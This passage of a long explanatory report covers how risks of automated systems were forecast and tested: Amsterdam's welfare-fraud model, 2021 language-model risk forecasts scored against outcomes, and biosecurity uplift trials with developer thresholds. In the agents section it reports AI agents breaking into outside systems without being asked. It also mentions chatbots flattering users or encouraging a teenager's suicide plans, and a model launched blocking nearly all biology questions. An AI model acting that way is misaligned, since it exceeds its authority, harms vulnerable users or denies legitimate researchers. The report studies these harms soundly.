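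A threat model sets out the obstacles between a system and a harm, so a reader can consider how likely someone is to get past each one. Canada's formula instead adds points for risk factors and contains no probabilities, so a score of 60% doesn't mean a 60% chance of harm. Likelihood appears only in the descriptions of its four levels, which refer to what a decision "will likely" do.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

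In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a program to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and they found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, catch more errors and avoid repeating the national childcare benefits scandal.

Amsterdam took extensive precautions in developing its welfare model, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because these can indicate ethnicity. They chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. The city also assessed the project's effects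 on data protection and human rights. It consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project.

Objections from the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, led the city to use fewer variables in the algorithm. In March 2022, the council still called for an end to the project. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that using an algorithm on everyone was therefore "disproportionate".

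Before the pilot, Amsterdam ran the model on welfare applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To test for fairness, the city had to choose which rate to compare across groups, the same choice at issue in the dispute over COMPAS. The figures for the original model come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

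| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That wouldn't equalise the false positive rate, which counts only applicants who didn't merit investigation. In these data, about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants merited investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, the false positive rate would still have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch ones.

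The first test found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged Dutch people and women. The designers then reweighted the training data, for example by giving less weight to non-Western nationals who had merited investigation. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and others grew, and the city hadn't checked for that.

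Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting wouldn't guarantee fairness for people who belong to several groups, such as migrant women. The city still ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model in a 2023 pilot.

### Forecasts and results

The city had published its expectations in Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in a public list of government algorithms.

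| The city's forecast | The pilot's result |
|---|---|
| The model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do | It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones |
| It identifies applications that need checking better than staff do | It was barely different from staff |
| It leads to fewer unnecessary investigations | It led to more investigations |

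All three forecasts look wrong, though the first is hard to judge because accounts of the pilot conflict. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications in parallel.

Chance may also explain some of the gap between men and women. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, it wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women, a gap of 2.2 points with a margin of error of about 3 points. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the gap is 6.6 points with a margin of about 4.6 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

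The rise in investigations was more foreseeable, and easier to explain, than the reversal of the bias. More than half of the cases in the training data had merited investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. If its scores were accurate for a population in which half the cases merited investigation, a score of 0.56 meant odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. If the real share was 7%, multiplying those odds by 7/93 gives about 0.10, or a probability of roughly 9%. Many people just above the cutoff would then have had nothing wrong with their applications. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was probably too low and would have been easy to raise.

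The project's manager wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council he was stopping the pilot. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

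The official assessments failed as predictions because they approved a model that did not do what the city expected. The critics' predictions were better, but not perfect. The Participation Council feared that the system would discriminate, and it did, though the people it wrongly flagged more often included Dutch nationals rather than migrants. De Zwart was right that fixing one disparity could leave others, but the published results don't cover the combinations of groups he had in mind.

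The city's testing of its forecasts worked much better. The city measured the same rate before and during the pilot, knew clearly what would count as failure, and stopped after a limited number of cases. This testing was a form of auditing, and it came late for the applicants whom investigators examined needlessly. Stopping the pilot also didn't remove the original problem, because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were also biased. It promised a report on their bias but has postponed it several times.

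A risk assessment can't prevent harm if nobody acts on its warnings. COA, the Dutch agency that houses asylum seekers, used an algorithm called GeoMatch to decide where to place refugees. According to Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, the pilot went ahead despite a warning in one of the risk assessments drawn up by independent bodies that some variables "unmistakably relate to the ethnicity" of the refugees and created a high risk of discrimination.

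### The missing follow-up

Amsterdam's forecasts can be checked because journalists obtained the model and persuaded the city to run tests on its data. The official register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as "out of use" but still presents all three forecasts as advantages and doesn't include the pilot's results.

Canada's rules come closer to requiring follow-up. Departments have to monitor outcomes, update their assessments on a schedule, and publish information on how well a system meets its programme's objectives. But a system can meet its objective of processing claims faster while wrongly refusing some of them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, written during the review of 2024 and 2025, still listed guidance on this reporting as "upcoming". Draft amendments in the Secretariat's *Text changes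 to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would have made departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which staff overrode the software. Those records would document outcomes, but someone would still have to compare them with the answers in the original assessment.

Comparing an assessment's predictions with later harms is difficult because a good assessment can prevent the harm it predicts. If officials predict that a system will wrongly refuse disabled applicants and then fix it, the refusals never happen, and the warning looks like a false alarm. To tell a prevented harm from a false alarm, a researcher needs to know what the officials changed. Canada's departments publish the assessment they complete just before launch, not the one from the design stage, so an outsider can't see which risks they found and removed. Departments needn't publish assessments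 for projects they abandon before launch, although some of these may be the cases where assessments prevented the most harm.

Researchers could still test whether the questionnaire's levels reflect risk. If they do, successful appeals and serious errors should be more frequent per thousand decisions for Level III systems than for Level I systems, after allowing for their different safeguards. The test would require the same records at every level, including Level I, where departments currently have the fewest duties. It would also require comparable scores. The maximum risk score has risen from 126 to 169 points, so a score of 35 would be Level II on the old scale (28%) but Level I on the new one (21%).

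## Which language-model risks did ethics researchers foresee, and which did they miss?

In 2021, two groups of researchers forecast the effects of language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word and can then write text of their own. Few people outside the field had used one at the time, because ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022. The researchers foresaw much of the harm that comes from ordinary use of chatbots, including invented facts and emotional dependence. They did not foresee how quickly the models would improve, or what the models would do once companies let them take actions.

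### The two forecasts and their authors

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models were getting too big. They warned about the energy the models use, the prejudices in text collected from the web, and readers' habit of finding meaning and intention in any fluent text. They urged researchers to collect only as much data as they could document.

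*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) listed 21 risks in six areas, from discrimination to job losses. It gave a mechanism for each area and marked the risks as "observed" or "anticipated". A shorter version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), defined observed risks as those already seen in language models and anticipated risks as those the team thought likely enough to deserve attention.

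Both groups included industry researchers. The Weidinger team worked mainly at DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, and drew on research in AI safety as well as AI ethics. Its members included Abeba Birhane, who later led the review of AI auditing. Emily Bender was at the University of Washington, but Timnit Gebru co-led an ethics team at Google. Bender and Gebru's paper lists four authors, one under a pseudonym. Bender (2022), a set of slides titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, credits four more collaborators by name, including Margaret Mitchell, who co-led the Google team with Gebru.

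Google objected to the paper before publication. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, the company fired Gebru for refusing to take her name off the paper, nine days before the conference accepted it. Google said she had resigned. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

### How to score them

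A forecast counts here if its authors published it before the event, named a mechanism, and made a checkable claim. Each forecast gets one of three verdicts. "Occurred as described" means the harm came about through the predicted mechanism. "Occurred differently" means it came about another way or affected other people. "Not seen at the predicted scale" means it exists but remains much smaller than predicted. A fourth label, "Not foreseen", covers important developments that neither text predicted.

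The label "observed" does not mean that anyone had been hurt. Weidinger and colleagues marked cheap disinformation as anticipated in 2021 and as observed in 2022. Their evidence was that readers couldn't tell machine-written fake news from fake news written by people, and that a student had fooled people with a blog post written by GPT-3. Nobody had found a real disinformation campaign that relied on such text. Weidinger and colleagues also changed the label for unequal access to the technology, from observed in 2021 to anticipated in 2022.

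| Subject | Forecast in 2021–22 | Outcome by 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased output | Models repeat the dominant prejudices of the web | Bias persists, but its direction varies | Occurred differently |
| Fabricated facts | People act on fluent falsehoods, including in law | Invented precedents in hundreds of court cases | Occurred as described |
| Leaked personal data | Models reproduce private details from training text | Researchers extracted some, but sharing features exposed whole conversations | Occurred differently |
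| Sexual deepfakes | None | Mass production of sexualised images | Not foreseen |
| Mass disinformation | Cheap text distorts public debate | Common, with little evidence of large effects | Not seen at the predicted scale |
| Emotional reliance | Users treat chatbots as human and trust them too far | Dependence on a measurable scale, and lawsuits over deaths | Occurred as described |
| Energy use | Wide use makes running models a heavy burden | Fast-growing demand from data centres | Occurred as described |
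| Creative work | Output replaces originals without infringing copyright | Largest payout concerned pirated training copies | Occurred differently |
| Entry-level work | Worse jobs and more inequality | Some evidence of fewer jobs for the young | Occurred differently |
| Speed of improvement | Larger models, but no forecast of their abilities | Very rapid gains in reasoning and coding | Not foreseen |
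| Agents acting on their own | People misuse models | Models also do damage that nobody requested | Not foreseen |

### Invented facts and leaked data

The best argument in either text explains why models fabricate. A model learns which sentences are likely, and a likely sentence need not be true. Weidinger and colleagues imagined a model trained only on true sentences, such as "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", that might still rate "Leila owns a cat" as quite likely. They concluded that making models bigger would not fully solve the problem. They also argued that a model that is right 99% of the time could be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people would rely on it.

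Courts have recorded this pattern in detail. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief full of invented cases. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim in which 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist. By the end of that year, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed several hundred such decisions worldwide. Opposing lawyers have a reason to check every citation, and judges publish their findings. In medicine nobody is required to check, so the lack of a similar list of harmed patients is weak evidence that patients are safer.

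Both groups also warned that models would leak personal data. Researchers had already made GPT-2 recite phone numbers and email addresses from its training text, and Bender and colleagues added that larger models were more vulnerable. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and others confirmed that commercial products had the same problem. With about $200 of queries to ChatGPT, they extracted more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word, some with personal details.

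In the best-known exposures of 2025, by contrast, users had clicked a button to share their chats, and search engines then indexed the pages. Forbes reported in August that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. These exposures fit a separate forecast in the taxonomy, that people would tell a human-seeming chatbot things they would otherwise keep private. Weidinger and colleagues expected companies or manipulative software to exploit those confidences, but these chats became public through a badly explained share button.

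### Bias, and the pictures neither group considered

Bender and colleagues expected models to reproduce the views of the people who write most of the web. GPT-2's developers trained it on pages linked from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Consistent with that expectation, GPT-3 completed "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of one set of tests.

Since then developers have trained their models further to change such answers, and the direction of bias has become harder to predict. In the résumé tests of 2025 and 2026, several chat models favoured Black and female candidates, the opposite of what the 2021 argument implies. The older pattern persists in some image generators. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Roberto Balestri ran four neutral prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", 400 times each on two image generators. More than 96% of the 3,200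 pictures showed people who looked white. Google's generator favoured women and OpenAI's favoured men, although both companies had presumably trained on much of the same web data.

Bender and colleagues wrote about text, and Weidinger and colleagues expressly set aside models that combine text with images, so neither group made a forecast about pictures. Around the turn of 2026, users got Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

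The two most cited forecasts about language models left out pornographic deepfakes, but researchers who studied deepfakes knew who the victims would be. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace had counted nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic, made without the subjects' consent. The forecasts missed this risk because they covered only one kind of model, and companies then combined text and images in one product.

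### Disinformation

Weidinger and colleagues thought that language models might make propaganda cheaper, and that the biggest danger was a false impression of majority opinion. They cited the automated submissions that swamped a 2017 American consultation on internet rules. Bender and colleagues feared that extremists would fill recruitment forums with invented sympathisers.

The 2024 elections were the first large test of predictions about AI misinformation. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan looked at 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive. They argued that false stories spread because people want them, and that cheap editing already met the demand. If they are right, forecasters were wrong to expect lower production costs to matter,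 because the scarce resource was attention.

The evidence has gaps. Meta counted only what its checkers rated, and it has an interest in a low number. Good machine-written propaganda would be the hardest to spot. In March 2025 the rating company NewsGuard reported a form of the problem that neither group had described: a network of pro-Russian sites had published millions of articles, which chatbots then picked up. Chatbots repeated the network's claims in about a third of NewsGuard's tests. Academics who tried different questions got about 5%, and suggested that chatbots drew on the network mainly for topics that reliable sources had neglected.

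### Emotional reliance

In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues classified overtrust in human-like chatbots as an anticipated risk. In their invented example, an anxious user asks for a therapist or a friend, and the chatbot claims to be a qualified therapist. They explained that people respond socially to a human-like program even when they know it is a program. They also cited a test in which a chatbot based on GPT-3 told a fictitious patient to commit suicide. Bender and colleagues separately warned that software made to mimic people risked causing extreme harm.

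OpenAI reported in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With some 800 million weekly users, each figure is about 1.2 million people. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and they can't show whether ChatGPT worsened anyone's condition, since many distressed people would have been distressed anyway.

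The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. Because the chat logs survive, the record of what ChatGPT wrote is unusually complete. But the logs can't show what Raine would have done without ChatGPT, the same problem that arose with Bernard Parker's judge.

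The forecasters identified the mechanism correctly but partly misjudged how severe the harm would be. The psychological harm they named in this passage was disappointment. They said little about children, or about chatbots that flatter users over weeks of conversation.

### Energy

Bender and colleagues began with environmental risks. They cited an estimate by Emma Strubell and others that one method of designing a model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. In 2021 a team from Google and Berkeley reported that the true figure was 88 times lower, about 3 tonnes. The team included Jeff Dean, so it had a stake in the answer, but it also had data on Google's hardware that outsiders lacked.

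The broader claim about energy use has held up better than the example. Bender and colleagues noted that running a popular model could eventually use more energy than training it, and Weidinger and colleagues expected the same. In 2025, the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres had used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. It projected that this would more than double by 2030, with AI as the main driver.

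Ordinary questions explain little of that. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, the 2.5 billion prompts a day that ChatGPT was receiving in mid-2025 would use 0.22 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.05% of the data-centre total. Longer tasks, video and training use far more, and companies rarely publish those figures. The verdict is therefore based on the total, and nobody outside the companies can say how much of it comes from language models.

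### Creative and entry-level work

Weidinger and colleagues warned that a model might write something different enough from an artist's work to be legal but similar enough to take its sales. In June 2025 a federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, treated nearly the same harm as the most important question in a case authors had brought against Meta. He thought models could flood the market with competing works, but he ruled for Meta because the authors had offered no real evidence of lost sales.

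In 2025 Anthropic agreed to the largest payment so far, $1.5 billion or about $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated books. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, so the payment was for how the company collected them. The harm that researchers forecast remains plausible but poorly measured.

Weidinger and colleagues thought language models were unlikely to cause mass unemployment in the short to medium term. They expected a few well-paid new jobs, many poor ones checking the software's output, and less need for customer-service staff. They did not single out beginners as especially at risk. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported from American payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to others. Older workers in the same jobs had not seen this decline.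 Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and found no effect on pay or hours larger than 1%.

The two studies are compatible because the Danish data stop in 2024 and cover mostly people who had jobs, while the American decline could come from firms that stopped hiring. Higher interest rates or a glut of programmers could also explain part of the American decline, though the American team tried to exclude these causes by comparing workers within the same firm.

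### Were the models only parrots?

Bender and colleagues called a language model "a stochastic parrot", a system that haphazardly stitches together word sequences without any reference to meaning. They reasoned that a model could never learn what words mean because its training data contains only the form of language. They concluded that high scores on tests of understanding came from tricks and that researchers who chased such scores were wasting effort.

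This argument makes two claims. The first is that a model has no intention to communicate and no one behind its words who can be held to them. No test score could refute that, and Bender has maintained it in her later work, including *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna. The second, that generated text draws on no "model of the world", can be tested. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found a representation of the state of the board inside it, and when they altered the representation, the model's next moves changed to match. The program had built a model of what the symbols described, at least for a simple game.

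Later abilities are harder to explain as recombination in any ordinary sense. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and models have gone well beyond that since. The change in training partly defends the parrot comparison, since the 2021 definition covered systems trained to predict strings and companies now also reward models for correct answers. But Bender and colleagues offered the comparison as a reason to expect little from larger language models, which are what the newer systems are built on. Their warning that fluent text can mislead people has held up, since it deceived lawyers.

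### Speed, and software that acts

Bender and colleagues listed models ranging from 340 million parameters in 2019 to 1.57 trillion in early 2021, and they expected models to keep growing for as long as size improved performance. They didn't say what the larger models would be able to do. They also thought that even large companies probably couldn't afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changing language, but companies now replace models so often that auditors struggle to test the same one twice.

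Professional forecasters also underestimated how quickly models would improve. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The forecasters predicted about 13%, and the best model scored 50%.

Weidinger and colleagues left out abilities that they thought were several years away and referred readers to AI safety research for those. This is their best defence for the risks they missed. However, their category of malicious use requires a person who intends harm, and in 2026 AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests without anyone asking them to. Such an event does not fit naturally under any of the 21 risks. The closest Weidinger and colleagues came to it was a remark that coding tools might come to need less and less human supervision.

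### What safety-minded writers expected

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. It released a small version at once and larger ones in May and August. When it released the full model in November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

Critics called OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 a publicity stunt that kept independent researchers from studying the model. The delay also gained little time, because two Brown University graduates published their own copy of the model in August. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built a fake-news generator called Grover, found that the best detector of Grover's text was Grover itself, which supports releasing such models. OpenAI replied that it was trying out a cautious approach that would matter more for later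 models. An absence of misuse can't show whether the caution worked, because GPT-2 may have written too badly to be worth misusing.

OpenAI made the same forecast about disinformation as the ethics researchers, so the same judgment applies to both. Writers concerned with AI safety better predicted the pace of progress. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI showed that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as its size, data and computing power grow, which gave a reason to expect steady gains. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a researcher at OpenAI, published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story in which AI assistants become common and take on longer tasks. But he also expected AI propaganda to reshape politics much more than it visibly has.

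Safety writers said little in those years about invented citations, lonely users or junior jobs. Ethics researchers and safety writers each forecast best the risks they were already studying, and both overestimated disinformation. This comparison draws on a handful of texts that people remember, and it might look different if it included the forgotten ones.

### Hindsight and long lists

Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. He gave groups of readers an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war with different endings, and each group thought the ending it was given was the more likely one. The taxonomy's example of an anxious user who wants a therapist now seems prophetic, but in 2021 it was one of about twenty examples, and nothing marked it as more important than the others.

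A long list of risks is also almost certain to include some correct predictions. If a team names 20 independent risks and each has a one-in-four chance of coming true, on average five will, and the chance that at least one will is 99.7%. *The AI risk repository* (2024) has since collected more than 700 risks, starting from the Weidinger taxonomy because it was widely cited. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) criticizes such taxonomies as too broad for assessing a particular product, because the same falsehood can be dangerous in political information and harmless in fiction.

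Vague wording also makes a forecast hard to disprove. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that language models may make disinformation cheaper, but that some people expect hiring humans to remain cheaper, so either outcome fits what they wrote. They gave no probabilities, dates or quantities, so nobody can check them for overconfidence the way one can check weather forecasters.

The researchers could answer that they were trying to prevent harms rather than predict them. Companies did limit and monitor access to their models, as the taxonomy recommended, and this may have prevented some of the disinformation it warned about. A company can use a list without probabilities to decide what to look for, but not what to look for first. In 2021 a ranking would have been more useful, because the list included both the harms that went on to do the most damage and many that have barely appeared.

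## How does safety research gather evidence about harms that have not happened yet?

Safety researchers usually build a threat model for one severe harm and test whichever steps they can. One well-studied case is whether a language model could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers have run a large laboratory trial on part of that question, and both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their models because they can't rule out that the models could help.

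### A threat model for biological weapons

| Link | In this example | Measured or judged? |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Someone with basic scientific training who wants to kill many people | Judged, from past attacks and intelligence reports |
| Capability | The model gives correct advice on producing a known pathogen | Measured, with tests on a computer |
| Pathway | Planning, getting materials, laboratory work, release | Judged, by specialists |
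| Obstacles | Scarce materials, lack of practical skill, the risk of getting caught | Practical skill partly measured, the rest judged |
| Measurable sign | Beginners with the model do better in a laboratory than beginners with only the internet | Measured |
| Threshold | The amount of help at which the developer has to act | Judged |
| Response | Blocking answers, restricting access, guarding the model against theft | Partly measured, by testers who try to get round the blocks |

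The choice of actor affects every later link. A student lacks laboratory skill, so researchers ask whether the model can make up for that. A government weapons programme already has skilled staff, so a model could mainly save them time or help them find something new. Anthropic worries about governments too, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active programmes. One of Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports has a separate threat model for novel weapons.

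There is little evidence about real actors. Anthropic (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of abuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Such cases suggest some people try, but they can't show how far they would have got. Past attacks suggest the obstacles are serious. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known casualties.

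An invented example shows how the steps toward an attack combine. Suppose 20 people a year try to make a weapon, 10% of them get the materials, 5% of those succeed in the laboratory, and 20% of those carry out an attack before anyone stops them. The expected number of attacks is 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.02 a year, or one in 50 years. If a language model made success in the laboratory 1.4 times as likely, the expected number would rise to 0.028 a year, or one in about 36 years.

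That 40% increase doesn't depend on the other numbers, provided the model affects only the laboratory step, but the absolute risk does. If each of the four numbers could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the starting estimate could be anywhere from one attack in 800 years to one in three years. An experiment can therefore measure how much a model changes one step, while people still disagree about whether the total risk is worth worrying about.

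### A trial with 153 beginners

Language models do very well on biology tests that need only a computer. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that allowed the comparison. But making a virus takes manual skill, which these problems didn't test.

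In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs improve novices' performance in biology. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked for eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

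The participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Together these tasks stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants were trained only in safety and, briefly, in using language models, and had to find a procedure and pick the right materials from a stock list themselves. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

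Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of those rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the main result is compatible with the models seriously hindering people or considerably helping them. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

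Results on individual tasks suggested a benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of the people with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance, and estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

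Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the trial's main result gave its organisers "some confidence there was not a large effect". That conclusion is fair if "large" means a fivefold improvement, but the data are also consistent with a 2.6-fold improvement. Whether that is large depends on the parts of the threat model that nobody has measured.

### Applying the result to newer models

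People disagreed about why the beginners with language models did no better. Better advice won't help much if they failed for lack of hands-on skill, but newer models could make a real difference if the advice was wrong.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' chats and notebooks for an explanation. In the DNA task, participants first had to work out which pieces to join, a step that needs only a computer. Sixty people in the language-model group ordered materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having ordered the right ones, but many had also ordered wrong pieces. According to the notebooks, only 29 used the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

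If the other 31 had started with a correct plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, wrong advice seems to have been part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

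Newer models don't automatically make people more capable. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than beginners using them. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, OpenAI tested models on 100 tasks that required interpreting raw experimental data, and reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. That skill helps a beginner only if she shows the model her results, and 40% of the participants who had language models in the 2025 trial never uploaded an image.

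Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models. They also tested the steps separately and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Someone working alone would have to do all of these, so even a large benefit in such a trial wouldn't show that a beginner could complete the whole project.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two new models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work, and the results appeared six months after that work ended. By the time trials like this publish results, companies will nearly always have replaced the models tested. METR argues that later trials could be quicker, and notes that the cost is similar to that of leading computer benchmarks.

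### Thresholds and precautions

Developers decide in advance what level of capability would require them to act. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model counts as "High" in biology if it could give beginners meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A "Critical" model could, for example, help an expert create a dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. The fixed 2021 baseline matters because a series of small improvements from one model to the next could otherwise pass unnoticed.

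Anthropic also has two thresholds. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's system card (the developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. For CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, Anthropic assesses whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work.

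Both companies have acted before they were sure that a model had crossed a risk threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its system card described a small test in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold improvement would add serious risk, based on assumptions about how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage it would do. The internet group averaged 25%, so even perfect scores would have been only a fourfold improvement. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.

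OpenAI did the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High in biology although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. Opus 4 was also tested in the laboratory trial, which found no large benefit for beginners. That result doesn't prove the precaution was wrong, because the trial measured laboratory work and Anthropic had measured planning.

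By 2026 the evidence was stronger. The Mythos Preview summary describes CB-1 as "likely crossed". In August, Anthropic said it was acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for giving significant help with chemical or biological weapons, according to a news item on the investment site Webull.

Safeguards can fail even when the threshold that triggers them works. Anthropic runs filters that should stop its models from helping with biological weapons. In its August Risk Report, it disclosed that these filters had not covered some use of its models by contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Safeguards that work can also block legitimate use. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including those from medical researchers.

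### Arguments over this kind of evidence

Critics object that threat models depend on long chains of unmeasured assumptions. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, for example, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from language models. That would follow, for instance, if beginners accounted for a quarter of the existing risk and the risk from them grew fivefold. But nobody has measured beginners' share of the risk, and the forecasters have a poor record of predicting the benefit from language models, which has been measured. For the 2025 trial, they had expected 12% of people to succeed with the internet and 27% with language models.

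Defenders can reply that people who ignore the risk also make assumptions but don't write them down. Writing out the chain of assumptions at least shows which number is most worth measuring next, and the 2025 trial measured one of these numbers.

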